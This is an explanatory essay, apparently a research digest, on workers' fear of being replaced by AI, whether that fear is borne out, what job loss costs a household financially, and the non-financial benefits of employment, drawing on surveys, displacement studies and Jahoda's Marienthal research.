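He also found that workers whose workplace was one standard deviation better than average had 13% to 24% lower odds of reporting a greater risk. Applied to the 19% of workers who were afraid in early 2026, that difference would give a share of 15% to 17%.

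These figures hold up when Makridis compares the same workers at different times, which rules out the explanation that pessimistic people rate both their managers and their prospects poorly. But a firm in trouble may start treating staff worse in the same month that it plans redundancies, and fear could also come first and make a worker think less of her manager.

Even if respectful managers do reduce fear, they may not make anyone's job safer. Gallup advises managers to explain what AI is for and which skills will remain central. This seems sensible, but the results don't show that such explanations work, because they are about respect and care for wellbeing.

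People who use AI more also tend to fear it more, but using it may not be the cause. Some may take up AI because they are afraid of being left behind. People also use AI most in the occupations and firms where it can do the most. Hartley and colleagues partly address this by comparing people of similar age, education, race and gender in the same broad occupation. Ten extra hours of AI use a week still went with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the chance of losing one's job. The researchers think people learn what AI can do by watching it work. The more fearful users were more likely to use it for programming (17% against 13%) and less likely to use it for writing (34% against 49%), but this may simply be because programmers are more worried than other people.

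In Finland, 15.5% of employees who used AI felt threatened, compared with 13.0% of those who didn't use it but worked somewhere that did, and 5.4% of those whose workplace had no AI. Most of the difference therefore comes from being in a workplace that uses AI rather than from using it oneself.

In Anthropic's June survey, however, people who handed whole tasks to Claude more often were more optimistic about what AI would do to their job security, pay and chances of finding a new job. This may be because enthusiasts are more willing to delegate, although the result hardly changed when Anthropic adjusted for how long people had used Claude. But in the company's earlier interviews, setting aside people whose work AI had slowed down, concern about displacement was highest among those whose work it had sped up most. Neither sample is representative. Gallup's and Hartley's surveys are better evidence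 that heavier users are more afraid on average, but they don't show that using AI made them so.

### Who is afraid and who has lost work

People in jobs more exposed to AI are only moderately more afraid of being replaced. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, workers in the more exposed occupations put their chance of losing their job to AI at 21%, compared with 16% in the less exposed ones. Exposure therefore accounts for little of the fear, since most of it is also present among people whose work AI can barely do.

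Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found a steeper pattern in the December interviews, where the share of people who said that AI was replacing them or soon would rose by 1.3 percentage points for every 10 points of observed exposure. The most exposed quarter said this three times as often as the least exposed quarter. But the interviewers hadn't asked about replacement directly, and Claude inferred both the occupations and the fears from what people happened to say.

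Younger people have more reason to worry, and early-career workers in the Anthropic interviews were much more likely than senior ones to express concern. In the June survey, 10% of users thought they would probably lose their own job within a year, for any reason, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance above 60%. These users may be right that junior workers are most at risk, but they may be wrong about how the harm happens, since the Stanford payroll study traced it to weaker hiring rather than dismissals.

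People's tendency to worry more about others than about themselves isn't necessarily wishful thinking. *Substance or Spectacle* (Ford, 2026) analysed a Pew survey from December 2022 in which 71% of workers expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general and 40% expected one on themselves. Both answers could be accurate if AI were going to transform 40% of jobs and everyone knew which ones. Ford also found that workers who expected a major general impact were more likely to expect a personal one, by about 40 percentage points among light users of AI and 50 among heavy users. ChatGPT had been released only two weeks earlier, so most of that use must have been of other kinds of AI.

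Wishful thinking may make some people less afraid of being replaced than they ought to be. In interviews by Frank Goethals and Jennifer Ziegelmayer, summarised in IÉSEG's *Workplace automation*, employees generally thought that other roles were more at risk than theirs, or that they were safer than others in the same role, which can't be true of everyone. In an experiment, reminding people that machines could take their jobs made them more anxious, but only briefly, because they soon persuaded themselves that their own job couldn't be automated.

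Hartley and colleagues also tested whether the feared losses had happened, using difference-in-differences to compare occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. For every ten-point increase in AI use predicted by an occupation's exposure, job advertisements fell by 2.7% and the share of workers becoming unemployed each month rose by 0.14 points. Chance could explain both changes. In the abstract, they conclude that workers' fears are not borne out.

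The estimates don't rule out a monthly rise of up to 0.37 points, which would add up to about 8.5% of workers over two years. The unemployment data also end in November 2025, while workers surveyed in March 2026 were forecasting up to March 2028. Hartley and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they can't tell whether workers are correctly forecasting losses or misreading their own experience of AI.

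A better test is to follow the people who were afraid. Bryson and colleagues did this using official records for Finns who had answered the 2018 survey. Between 2019 and 2023, those who had feared replacement were no more likely than others to change occupation, return to education or become unemployed, except in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, when they were more likely to become unemployed. But only about 300 respondents had feared replacement, and almost all of the period was before generative AI.

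### Whether the fear is reasonable

Four years after ChatGPT's release, AI explains only a small number of layoffs, and most workers who expected it to replace them still have their jobs. Some people therefore argue that these workers' fear is irrational and should lessen with each year that passes without large job losses.

The usual defense of this fear is that a low rate of job loss now is compatible with a high chance of loss later. Suppose AI displaces 0.5% of an occupation's workers this year. If the rate stays the same, a worker's chance of displacement within five years is about 2.5%. If it doubles every year, the chance is about 15%. This year's data would be the same in both cases. Even a small chance can justify concern if the loss would be severe, as with a house fire.

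This reply only works if there is reason to expect the rate to rise. There is, because AI's abilities are growing quickly and losses could climb steeply once it can do the last few tasks in a job. Workers who use AI every day may notice this before it appears in employment figures. But a programmer who watches AI write her code can only see how much of her work it can do. She can't tell from that whether clients will want more software, and her job may depend on that demand.

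Even so, an average chance of 20% within two years is probably much too high. It would mean that more than 30 million Americans lose their jobs to AI by March 2028, and there was no sign of anything close to that by late 2026. It also fits poorly with workers' answers to broader questions. Hartley and colleagues cite estimates that US workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason at 13% to 18% a year, or 24% to 33% over two years, so AI alone would have to cause most of the job losses they expect. People may give higher numbers when a question names one frightening cause.

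Gallup's 18% is easier to defend because it is a share of people and covers five years. If "likely" means at least a 50% chance, those employees would be right on average if half of them, or 9% of all employees, lost their jobs to AI by early 2031. That loss would be large but within the range of serious forecasts.

### Changing careers and majors

Some people act on the fear before anything happens to their job, by saving more, spending less or looking for other work. When workers in Gallup's panel thought their job was at least somewhat likely to be eliminated, they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively job hunting than when they didn't. They were also less satisfied, less engaged and more burned out.

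A few people leave their profession altogether. *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts The Guardian's November 2026 interviews with Americans who had left white-collar careers because they expected AI to erode those careers. A software engineer had joined the police, and a publicist had decided to study comparative literature. The newspaper presented these as individual stories, not as evidence of an exodus, and nobody knows how many people have made similar moves. The publicist also described burnout, and the engineer said that AI had taken much of the thinking and fun out of coding. His complaint, like Ben's, is partly about qualitative loss, which keeping his job would not have solved.

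Workers who leave a job early because they fear being replaced can lose a lot of income. Median pay for US software developers is about $136,000. Suppose a developer earning that much moves to a job that pays $80,000, which she could also have found after a dismissal. If she leaves three years before her old job would have disappeared, she gives up $168,000 and gains no protection. Financially, leaving early makes sense only if waiting would make the move harder, perhaps because the new employer has an age limit or many other programmers would be applying by then. Official projections still show the number of US software developers growing by 10% between 2025 and 2035.

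Students can change direction more easily, and they may be doing so. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *College students are voting with their feet on AI* that Goldman Sachs found enrolment in both computer science and computer programming fell by more than a tenth in 2025–26. Enrolment in healthcare and engineering rose by about 3% on average. The bank's economists worked out which jobs graduates of more than 180 majors go into and scored each major by how easily AI could automate those jobs. Students began moving away from the riskier majors in 2024–25, with no such pattern before then.

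The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI*. It finds that enrolment in the degrees most exposed to AI was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017, despite the fall in computer science. Much of the disagreement is about engineering, which the think tank counts as highly exposed and Goldman treats as a relatively safe choice. Both could be right, because AI may speed up much of an engineer's work without being able to replace the engineer.

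The comparison with 2017 also includes five years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of how students have reacted to AI. In the think tank's own figures for 2024 to 2025 alone, enrolment tended to grow less in degrees more exposed to AI, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Neither analysis shows that fear of AI caused the fall in computer science. Students had also seen several years of weak hiring in technology. In a poll by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, 42% of bachelor's students said AI had made them reconsider their major, and 16% said they had changed fields because of it. But the pollsters didn't ask which way they moved, and some may have switched to a subject where they would learn to use AI.

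If many students avoid computing, those who stay will face less competition. Suppose there are 60 jobs for every 100 graduates, so that 60% of graduates find one. If 10% fewer students graduate and the number of jobs stays the same, 67% do. Students choosing a major now will mostly graduate around 2030, so those who avoid computing are assuming that the number of jobs will fall faster than the number of graduates.

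## Financial security

A person's financial security depends on their current income, the risk that it will fall, and their means of absorbing the fall, such as savings, insurance or a partner's pay. Salary data cover only current income. Suppose Carla, the lawyer who lies awake over forecasts, earns $120,000 a year, and losing her job would cost her $168,000 (the household example below derives this figure). If her chance of losing it rises from 2% to 7% a year, her expected loss grows by $8,400 a year, equal to a 7% pay cut, even though her salary hasn't changed. Most people would give up more than $8,400 to avoid the extra risk, for the same reason that they insure their houses.

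Professionals tend to have more savings than other workers, but they often have more to lose. The skills they spent years acquiring may be worth little in another occupation, and they must still repay any debt they took on for training. Governments usually cap unemployment benefit, so it replaces a smaller share of high pay than of low pay.

It is unclear whether education makes losing a job more or less costly overall. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews conflicting evidence. In one study, wages after displacement fell by 20% for people with a bachelor's degree and by 3% for those who had not finished high school. But a Swedish study found smaller losses among more educated workers.

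### What losing a job has cost

The classic study of these losses, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1992), followed the earnings of Pennsylvania workers from 1974 to 1986, including 9,568 who left an employer after at least six years. Six years after leaving, those whose firms had cut more than 30% of their staff were earning about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss of 25%. Their earnings showed little sign of recovery after the third year. People who left healthier firms recovered within three to five years, but some of them had probably quit.

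The earnings of workers displaced from shrinking firms were already falling behind three years before they left, and by their last quarter were about $1,000 below the expected level. Coworkers who kept their jobs also appear to have earned about $300 a quarter less than they would have at another firm. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that displaced workers were losing $1,500 a quarter five years on when compared with workers across the state, but $1,200 when compared with these coworkers.

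Workers who lost their jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s fared badly, especially in steel. In one study, workers displaced from the primary metals industry were still losing $11,200 a year in earnings five years later. Those from finance and services were losing $2,530, or about 11% of what the median displaced worker in the study had earned. The figure for finance and services is probably the better guide for professionals.

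*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used Social Security records from across the US for 1974 to 2008 to study men aged 50 or under who lost their jobs in a mass layoff after at least three years with the same employer. Their lost earnings over 20 years added up to 1.4 years of previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. These totals discount later losses by 5% a year, so $1,000 lost ten years after the layoff counts as about $610.

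| Loss of annual earnings | Job lost in an expansion | Job lost in a recession |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 25% | 39% |
| 10 to 20 years later | About 10% | 15% to 20% |

These averages describe an unusually costly kind of job loss. Davis and von Wachter point out that US employers lay off millions of workers every quarter, and many of those workers, perhaps most, lose little money. The losses may also look somewhat larger than they are because the comparison group contains only people who stayed with their employer for the next few years, which partly reflects good luck.

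US unemployment is now well below 6%, so the lower figure of 1.4 years seems to apply. But the national rate may be a poor guide to a professional's prospects, because people with stable careers have found it much harder to get a new job since 2022, according to Richmond Fed research. A lawyer who loses her job now might therefore do worse than people usually do when unemployment is this low.

### When technology is the cause

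Workers who lose a job to new technology seem to fare worse than other displaced workers. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a Goldman Sachs analysis of more than 20,000 Americans from two generations. In the ten years after losing their jobs, technology-displaced workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. They also took about a month longer to find work and tended to move into more routine jobs. Goldman's economists counted workers as technology-displaced if they lost jobs in the occupations where technology had reduced employment most. Some of these workers probably lost their jobs for other reasons, so the estimate may understate the difference.

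Changing skill requirements are one reason for the larger losses. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) used online job advertisements to measure how much employers' skill requirements had changed in each occupation. They estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. A displaced bookkeeper, for example, may find that every bookkeeping vacancy now requires software she has never used, so she takes a lower-paid job that she can already do. Their own summary, which has the same title, adds that the larger losses come from people who leave the fastest-changing occupations.

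Other evidence also suggests that people lose pay because their skills no longer fit. *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (2020) reports that people who lost jobs in the Great Recession earned less afterwards mainly because their hourly pay was lower. Only 11% of the loss came from leaving an employer that paid everyone well. The rest probably came mostly from having skills that the new employer did not need, or from losing a job that had suited the worker unusually well.

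If AI takes over contract review at every law firm, a lawyer who is very good at it can't sell that skill to a competitor, as she could after an ordinary layoff. Her losses would then depend heavily on her next job. In a study that Manning and Aguirre cite, displaced workers who moved into jobs requiring more skill were earning as much within seven years as they would have if they hadn't been displaced, but those who moved into jobs requiring less skill never caught up.

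An occupation can also shrink without most of its workers losing much income. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, estimate that Swedish workers in declining occupations lost no more than 2% to 5% of their total earnings between 1986 and 2013, though 5% of earnings over those 28 years is still 1.4 years' pay. Davis and von Wachter estimate a larger loss for men laid off in mass layoffs in an average year, at 12% of the present value of their future earnings. These estimates are consistent because many people in a declining occupation are never dismissed. Some retire, some find other work in time, and employers can shrink the occupation by hiring fewer newcomers. AI could cause either kind of loss, depending partly on how fast firms adopt it.

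### Starting a career in a weak market

These studies of displacement don't cover people like David, the law graduate who can't find a first job, but a bad start can also be expensive. Manning and Aguirre cite a 2012 study by Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz as evidence that people who enter the labour market during a recession can earn less for years. Suppose a graduate would otherwise have earned $60,000 a year but starts on 13% less, like graduates of the most exposed majors in the Census Bureau study, and the gap closes in equal steps over ten years. She loses $7,800 in the first year and about $43,000 in all. If the setback also keeps her out of jobs that lead to promotion, the gap might never close completely.

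Goldman's economists are more optimistic, concluding that fears about new graduates may be exaggerated. In their data, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over the decade as other technology-displaced workers, because they changed occupations more easily and moved into more analytical jobs. However, these workers already had experience and contacts from the jobs they lost, so their recovery is fairly weak evidence about David's chances. Even with those advantages, Lichtenberg reports, people displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 built up less wealth than others, largely because they bought homes later.

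### One household over five years

Carla once guessed that losing her job would cost her $150,000. Suppose she loses it, spends six months out of work, and then finds a job that pays $96,000, 20% less than the $120,000 she would have kept earning if she hadn't been dismissed. Suppose too that her state pays half of previous earnings in unemployment benefit, up to $600 a week, for 26 weeks.

| Over five years | Amount |
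|---|---|
| Pay lost during six months without work | $60,000 |
| Pay lost in the next four and a half years, at $24,000 a year | $108,000 |
| Total loss | $168,000 |
| Unemployment benefit | $15,600 |
| Loss after benefit | $152,400 |

Over five years, Carla loses 28% of what she would have earned, or 1.4 years' pay. Davis and von Wachter found the same average loss over 20 years for workers who lost jobs when unemployment was low, so Carla does worse than average. Her pay cut is not rare, though. Of the long-serving American workers who lost jobs between 2007 and 2009 and had found work by January 2010, 36% were earning at least 20% less than before.

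Almost two thirds of Carla's loss comes after she is back at work, when she no longer counts as unemployed and receives no benefit. While she is unemployed, the cap limits her benefit to $600 a week, or 26% of her old pay, instead of the $1,154 that would replace half of it. A colleague on $50,000 would get the full half, or $481 a week.

Whether she gets through the six months depends on her savings. If her household spends $6,000 a month and has no other income, it needs $36,000. Ignoring tax, benefits cover $15,600 of this, and the other $20,400 has to come from savings. Savings of $25,000 would be enough, but if she also pays $1,000 a month on student loans, she runs out of money during the sixth month. In practice, households usually cut back. Manning and Aguirre cite a Danish study in which people who lost their jobs reduced their spending by 30% of the income they had lost.

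Savings can't make up for years of lower pay. Suppose Carla has no student loans, and her take-home pay falls from $7,300 to $6,000 a month. She can still pay her bills, but she no longer saves the $1,300 a month she used to. Over four and a half years, that comes to about $70,000 she would have had for retirement or for the next time she lost a job.

She might lose less by waiting for a better offer. If three more months of searching led to a job at $108,000, her total loss would be $141,000, which is $27,000 less than if she had taken the first job. But her benefit stops after six months, so she would need about $38,000 in savings to wait that long, and with only $25,000 she has to take the first job.

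### Who could absorb a loss

Manning and Aguirre measure how well workers in 356 US occupations could cope with displacement. Their index of adaptive capacity gives equal weight to four factors: savings, how well the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, how many jobs there are where its workers live, and how many of those workers are 55 or older (which lowers the score). Savings are the median worker's wealth excluding homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debt. Scores are percentiles, so a score of 75 means that the average worker in the occupation has more adaptive capacity than 75% of US workers.

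People in occupations more exposed to automation tend to have a greater capacity to adapt, with a correlation of 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt, and most of them do clerical and administrative work.

| Occupation | Exposure to AI | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
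|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Legal secretaries | 75% | 37 | 155,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries (except legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |

Financial analysts and office clerks are equally exposed to AI, but an analyst is more likely to have savings and to live in a city with many employers. If both were dismissed, the analyst might easily lose more money, but she would still be less likely to miss a rent payment or have to take the first job on offer. Of the four components, savings have the strongest link with exposure, because AI is good at work that has paid well.

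Accountants, computer programmers and financial advisers are exceptions among professionals. Despite their savings, they score only moderately for such exposed occupations, because their skills are relatively specialised or many of them are older. Manning and Aguirre cite a study which found that displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44.

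The index is most useful if AI displaces a few people at a time. A financial analyst's skills count as transferable if they resemble those needed in other large or growing occupations, but AI may be able to do much of the work in those occupations too. If AI displaced analysts, programmers and marketing managers in the same year, many of them would apply for the same jobs. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that past patterns may not hold if AI makes whole skills redundant. They also warn that averages hide large differences within an occupation. A 27-year-old analyst with student debt and no savings gets the same score as a colleague who has paid off her mortgage.

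### What fear costs

Fear of losing a job can affect people's finances even if they keep it. They may save more and put off buying a home or a car. If the forecasts of job loss prove wrong, they will still have the extra savings, but they will have lived less well in the meantime. Workers who were too nervous to ask for a raise can't recover the pay they missed. For someone earning $120,000, a 3% raise would have been worth $18,000 over five years.

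Hartley and colleagues cite several studies showing that workers change their spending when they expect a layoff. There is little evidence that fear of AI in particular makes people save more, and one survey suggests the opposite. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) uses a Federal Reserve survey of about 1,300 US household heads, carried out in December 2024 and again a year later. After adjusting for income, age and other differences, workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year.

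This may be because some worried workers have nothing left to save. The link between worry and lower expected saving was strongest among people who could afford less than a year earlier. Others may expect to lose their job within the year and have to live off their savings. The question was about planned saving, not actual saving, and it counted investing separately, so a worried worker who planned to move money from a savings account into shares might also have said yes. Chapleau and colleagues adjusted for whether people's saving had already fallen, but general pessimism about money could still explain part of the result.

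Evidence on purchases is weaker still. MPA's *Job security fears drive Americans to delay major purchases* describes a survey, not specifically about AI, in which 30% of workers were making or planning major purchases sooner because of how they felt about their job security. Buying a house before a possible dismissal can make sense because banks prefer to lend to people with jobs, but it leaves buyers with less cash if they are dismissed.

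AI could also lower pay without replacing anyone, by giving employers an alternative when they negotiate. Leduc and Liu (2019) model this in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*. In a simplified version with invented numbers, an analyst produces work worth $140,000 a year and could earn $80,000 elsewhere. If the firm has no other way to get the work done, the two sides have $60,000 to divide, and an equal split gives her $110,000. Now suppose the firm could instead use software that does the job less well but leaves it with a $20,000 profit. The firm won't accept less than that from employing her, so only $40,000 remains to divide, and her pay falls to $100,000 even though the firm never buys the software and no automation shows up in the data.

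It is hard to tell whether this is already happening. Bracha, Hagler and Tang (2026) analysed the same Federal Reserve survey in *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. Workers who had some contact with AI reported how far they agreed that it had made them more productive. Of those who neither agreed nor disagreed, 21% worried about losing their job to AI, and about 3% said it had made them more likely to ask for a raise. Of those who strongly agreed, 6% were worried and 14% said they were more likely to ask for a raise because of AI.

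Feeling more productive may matter more to wage demands than feeling safe, although the pattern looks like fear holding those demands down. Workers who strongly disagreed that AI had made them more productive were also mostly unworried, yet few of them were more likely to ask for a raise. Bracha and colleagues also note that the confident group is only 6% of workers.

Workers often get a raise by moving to another employer or threatening to. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, find that since language models arrived, job switching has fallen more among workers with high AI exposure and adoption than among others. Some of these workers may be afraid to move, but weak hiring in exposed occupations makes a shortage of openings at least as likely an explanation.

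Workers who fear losing their jobs to technology are more likely to say they are willing to retrain. The University of Oxford's *Employees who fear technology-induced unemployment more likely to retrain* reports this from a survey of 18,000 workers in 16 countries, 30% of whom had this fear. Golin and Rauh found the same link in a representative US sample in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*. When they told some workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs to automation, it changed how much tax and government support the workers wanted, but not their intentions to protect themselves. Perhaps people who are inclined to retrain also think more about the risks to their jobs, or perhaps one statistic is not enough to change career plans.

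### Insurance and retraining

Unemployment insurance helps people pay their bills while they look for work, but it does little for their later pay. Manning and Aguirre review the main studies. Severance payments worth two months' earnings allowed people to search for longer, but with no economically significant gain in wages. In Austria, nine extra weeks of benefits raised pay in the next job by 0.5%, which would be about $480 a year for Carla. In Germany, longer benefits lowered pay in the next job, possibly because employers are wary of applicants who have been out of work for long. Carla was therefore probably too optimistic in hoping for a much better offer after three more months.

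Cash payments may do more for job security. In another study in the review, people who lost their jobs were much less likely to be in permanent employment afterwards, but the drop was significantly smaller for those who received a lump sum. The payment's effect was twice as large for people who were short of cash. Such payments would presumably help a junior employee in debt more than a senior professional with savings.

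Raising the cap on benefits would help professionals most directly. If Carla received half her old pay with no upper limit, she would get $30,000 instead of $15,600, and would need only $6,000 of her savings to get through the six months. But most of the extra money would go to people who earned well and were more likely to have savings already, and Carla would still lose about $138,000 over five years.

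Wage insurance targets the larger part of the loss. It pays people who return to work for less money some of the difference between their old and new pay. If a scheme paid half the difference for two years, Carla would get $24,000, more than she gets in unemployment benefit but only 14% of her total loss. Because it pays only people who are working, it should encourage them to return sooner. Accepting the $96,000 job three months earlier would reduce her loss by another $24,000. But the subsidy could also lead people to take jobs that waste their skills. If moving into less skilled work permanently damages earnings, as the study of job moves suggests it might, two years of payments would not make up for it.

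Retraining could in principle prevent more of the loss, since outdated skills seem to cause so much of it. In Goldman's data, people who took a vocational or technical course within three years of displacement had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the following decade and were 10 points less likely to become unemployed again. If Carla's pay gain built up evenly to 2% over ten years, she would earn about $9,600 more on a salary of $96,000. If another spell of unemployment would cost her $48,000, reducing its likelihood by 10 points would be worth a further $4,800. The combined gain of about $14,400 would justify a $5,000 evening course, but not six months of full-time study, which would cost her $48,000 in lost pay.

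These benefits may also be overestimated, because people who choose to retrain are often more motivated or better able to afford it. A working paper that Harvard (2025) describes looked at earnings before and after training under the US Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, and found a positive effect for displaced workers across the board. But people who have just lost a job usually earn more a year later whether or not they train, so the training may not have caused all of the increase.

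AI also makes it harder to choose what to study. A bookkeeper who lost her job to accounting software in the 1990s could learn the software and expect to use it for years, but a lawyer who spends two years learning data analysis may finish to find that AI does most of that work too. A short course that leads directly to a job opening carries less of this risk than a second degree, though it may raise pay less.

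## What a job provides besides pay

If a government replaced all of Carla's lost pay, she might still be worse off without her job. Nobody would expect her anywhere at nine, her clients would stop calling, and she would have no easy answer when people asked what she did. Psychologists call what she would miss the latent benefits of employment: time structure, social contact, shared purpose, status and activity. If people can get these only from a job, even very generous payments can't fully make up for losing one.

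### Marienthal and the five benefits

The idea that a job provides more than pay comes from research in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed at the start of the Great Depression. By 1932, three quarters of the village's families had nobody in work (Susskind, 2023, *Work and meaning in the age of AI*). The social scientists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village in the winter of 1931–32 (Jeřábek, 1997, *Marienthal*). Their team collected material including records on 478 families, 62 life histories and time sheets from 80 people (Migrant Knowledge, 2020).

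The unemployed villagers of Marienthal had far more free time than before but did less. They borrowed fewer library books, dropped out of political parties and walked more slowly in the street. The psychologist Oscar Oeser reported that 88 of 100 men carried no watch and that families were usually late even for meals. In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel concluded that long unemployment makes people so apathetic that they stop using even the few opportunities they have left.

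But the villagers were also very poor. In a 1932 account of the fieldwork, Lazarsfeld says the team heard conflicting reports about children's school lunches, so they counted the lunches. Parents gave their children plenty of food just after each relief payment and let them go hungry in the days before the next. An unemployed villager might give up his newspaper because he has lost his sense of purpose or because he can't afford it. The Marienthal study can't show whether the lack of work or the lack of money did more damage.

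Jahoda later turned the findings into a theory, which *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) summarises. People take jobs to earn money, the manifest function of employment. They get the five latent benefits as a by-product, whether or not they want them.

| Latent benefit | What it means | Example for a junior lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Time structure | A rhythm to the day, week and year that someone else sets | Office hours and court dates |
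| Social contact | Regular contact with people outside the family | Colleagues and clients |
| Shared purpose | Being useful to others as part of something larger | Closing a deal with a team |
| Status | Being valued by other people and by society | Being able to say she is a lawyer |
| Activity | Goals from outside that push a person to act | A contract due on Friday |

Jahoda claimed that people need all five of these benefits to stay mentally healthy, and that only employment provides enough of them regularly enough. She accepted that hobbies and volunteering provide some of them, but thought they could rarely replace a job completely.

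Jahoda thought that almost any job provides the latent benefits, but professional purpose comes from practising a particular skilled occupation. A lawyer who becomes a hotel receptionist could regain all five benefits and still miss practising law.

### Money and control

The psychologist David Fryer offered a rival explanation, the agency restriction model, which holds that people make plans and try to carry them out, but a lack of money stops them. On this view, the men of Marienthal could have organised their own lives without a factory's schedule if they had been able to pay for things and count on next month's income.

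*Long-term unemployment leads to disengagement and apathy* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) reports a study in which people who had been unemployed for a long time tended to feel less control over their lives and to withdraw from life. This fits both accounts, since Fryer would blame the shortage of money and Jahoda would blame having too little to fill their days.

If Fryer is right, people with a secure income but no job should do about as well as people who work, whereas Jahoda's account implies that they should do nearly as badly as the unemployed. The cleanest test would be to randomly assign people to receive either a job or the same money without work.

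Surveys offer a weaker test, but there are many of them. Paul and colleagues combined 106 studies and calculated how much more of each benefit employed people report than unemployed people do. They also estimated how strongly each benefit is associated with mental health when the others are held constant. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough estimate of how much each benefit contributes to the difference in mental health between the groups.

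| What a job provides | Gap between employed and unemployed (standard deviations) | Link with mental health | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Shared purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Before rounding, the products add up to 0.46 standard deviations. Income contributes more than any single latent benefit, but the five latent benefits together contribute about two thirds of the total. Jahoda thought money would matter little in a modern welfare state, but Paul and colleagues conclude that she was too optimistic.

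This calculation is right only if the benefits affect mental health and not the other way round. A depressed person may feel useless and feel that her days lack structure whatever she does, which would make the latent benefits look more important than they are. The six benefits together explain only 19% of the variation in people's mental health.

Aitken, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Work*, pooled 90 sources covering 69,723 people and concluded that Jahoda and Fryer were both partly right. Money and four of the latent benefits (all except activity) statistically accounted for the whole link between unemployment and distress. They accounted for less of the link between unemployment and lower life satisfaction, and money was especially closely tied to satisfaction.

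### Jobs and cash in a refugee camp

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) compared paid work with cash alone among 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. Over eight weeks, one group worked about three days a week for an average of 450 taka ($5.30) a week. They walked around their part of the camp four times a day and recorded what their neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours. A second group received the same amount just for answering a short weekly survey. A control group received 50 taka for the survey.

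The job raised an index of well-being by 0.21 units compared with the control group. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, an increase that could be due to chance. Depression scores fell by 0.24 standard deviations in the working group. A year of weekly counselling for refugees in the same camps had lowered them by 0.15. Both the job and the cash increased life satisfaction, which fits Aitken and colleagues' result about money.

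Afterwards, the researchers offered the workers another week of work at various wages. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. About 55% preferred unpaid work to receiving 200 taka for a brief survey, roughly the average participant's savings.

This is strong evidence that a job can be good for people for reasons other than pay, but weaker evidence for Jahoda's list. Giving some workers a calendar of their shifts in advance made no difference to their well-being, and the job hardly changed how workers spent the rest of their time. Social contact and serving the community didn't seem to explain much of the benefit either. The clearest change was that workers felt more valuable to their families. This effect came almost entirely from men. Their sense of their standing at home improved with a job and slipped with cash alone, while women's improved with either.

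The job increased people's sense of control over their lives more than the cash did. Fryer could reply that eight weeks of payments don't give anyone a secure future. That is true, but it doesn't explain the difference, because the job was just as temporary.

Hussam and colleagues warn against applying their results to other settings, and a law firm is very different from a refugee camp. Refugees in the camps can't legally take formal jobs, and the participants reported about eight hours of leisure a day, much of it idle, so almost any activity might have helped. A displaced lawyer has more to do and can look for work, so a small job would probably help her less. But she may have built much more of her identity around her career than the participants built around their eight weeks of counting neighbours, and so have more to lose. The experiment shows that the non-financial value of work can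 be large, but it doesn't measure that value for professionals.

### Retirees, lottery winners and guaranteed income

Retirees have an income but no job, and many are former professionals. Paul and colleagues found that retirees report 0.70 standard deviations fewer latent benefits than employed people, a gap at least as large as the 0.61 for unemployed people. But retirees mostly lack social contact and activity, the two benefits with the weakest links to mental health, and they have almost as much status as people in work. Repeating the multiplication above with the significant differences gives a loss in mental health of about 0.19 standard deviations for retirees, compared with 0.32 for unemployed people from the latent benefits alone.

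Some professionals take retirement much harder than others. *The AI jobs crisis is a retirement crisis arriving decades early* (Hills, 2026) describes a Swedish study in which people who had based their self-esteem on success at work tended to have more symptoms of depression after retiring. In a study of more than 3,000 Chinese retirees, former leaders of state work units were more depressed than their peers, though less so if they stayed socially active. Hills, a former president of The Washington Post, argues that professionals who lose their jobs to AI will have the same experience decades early.

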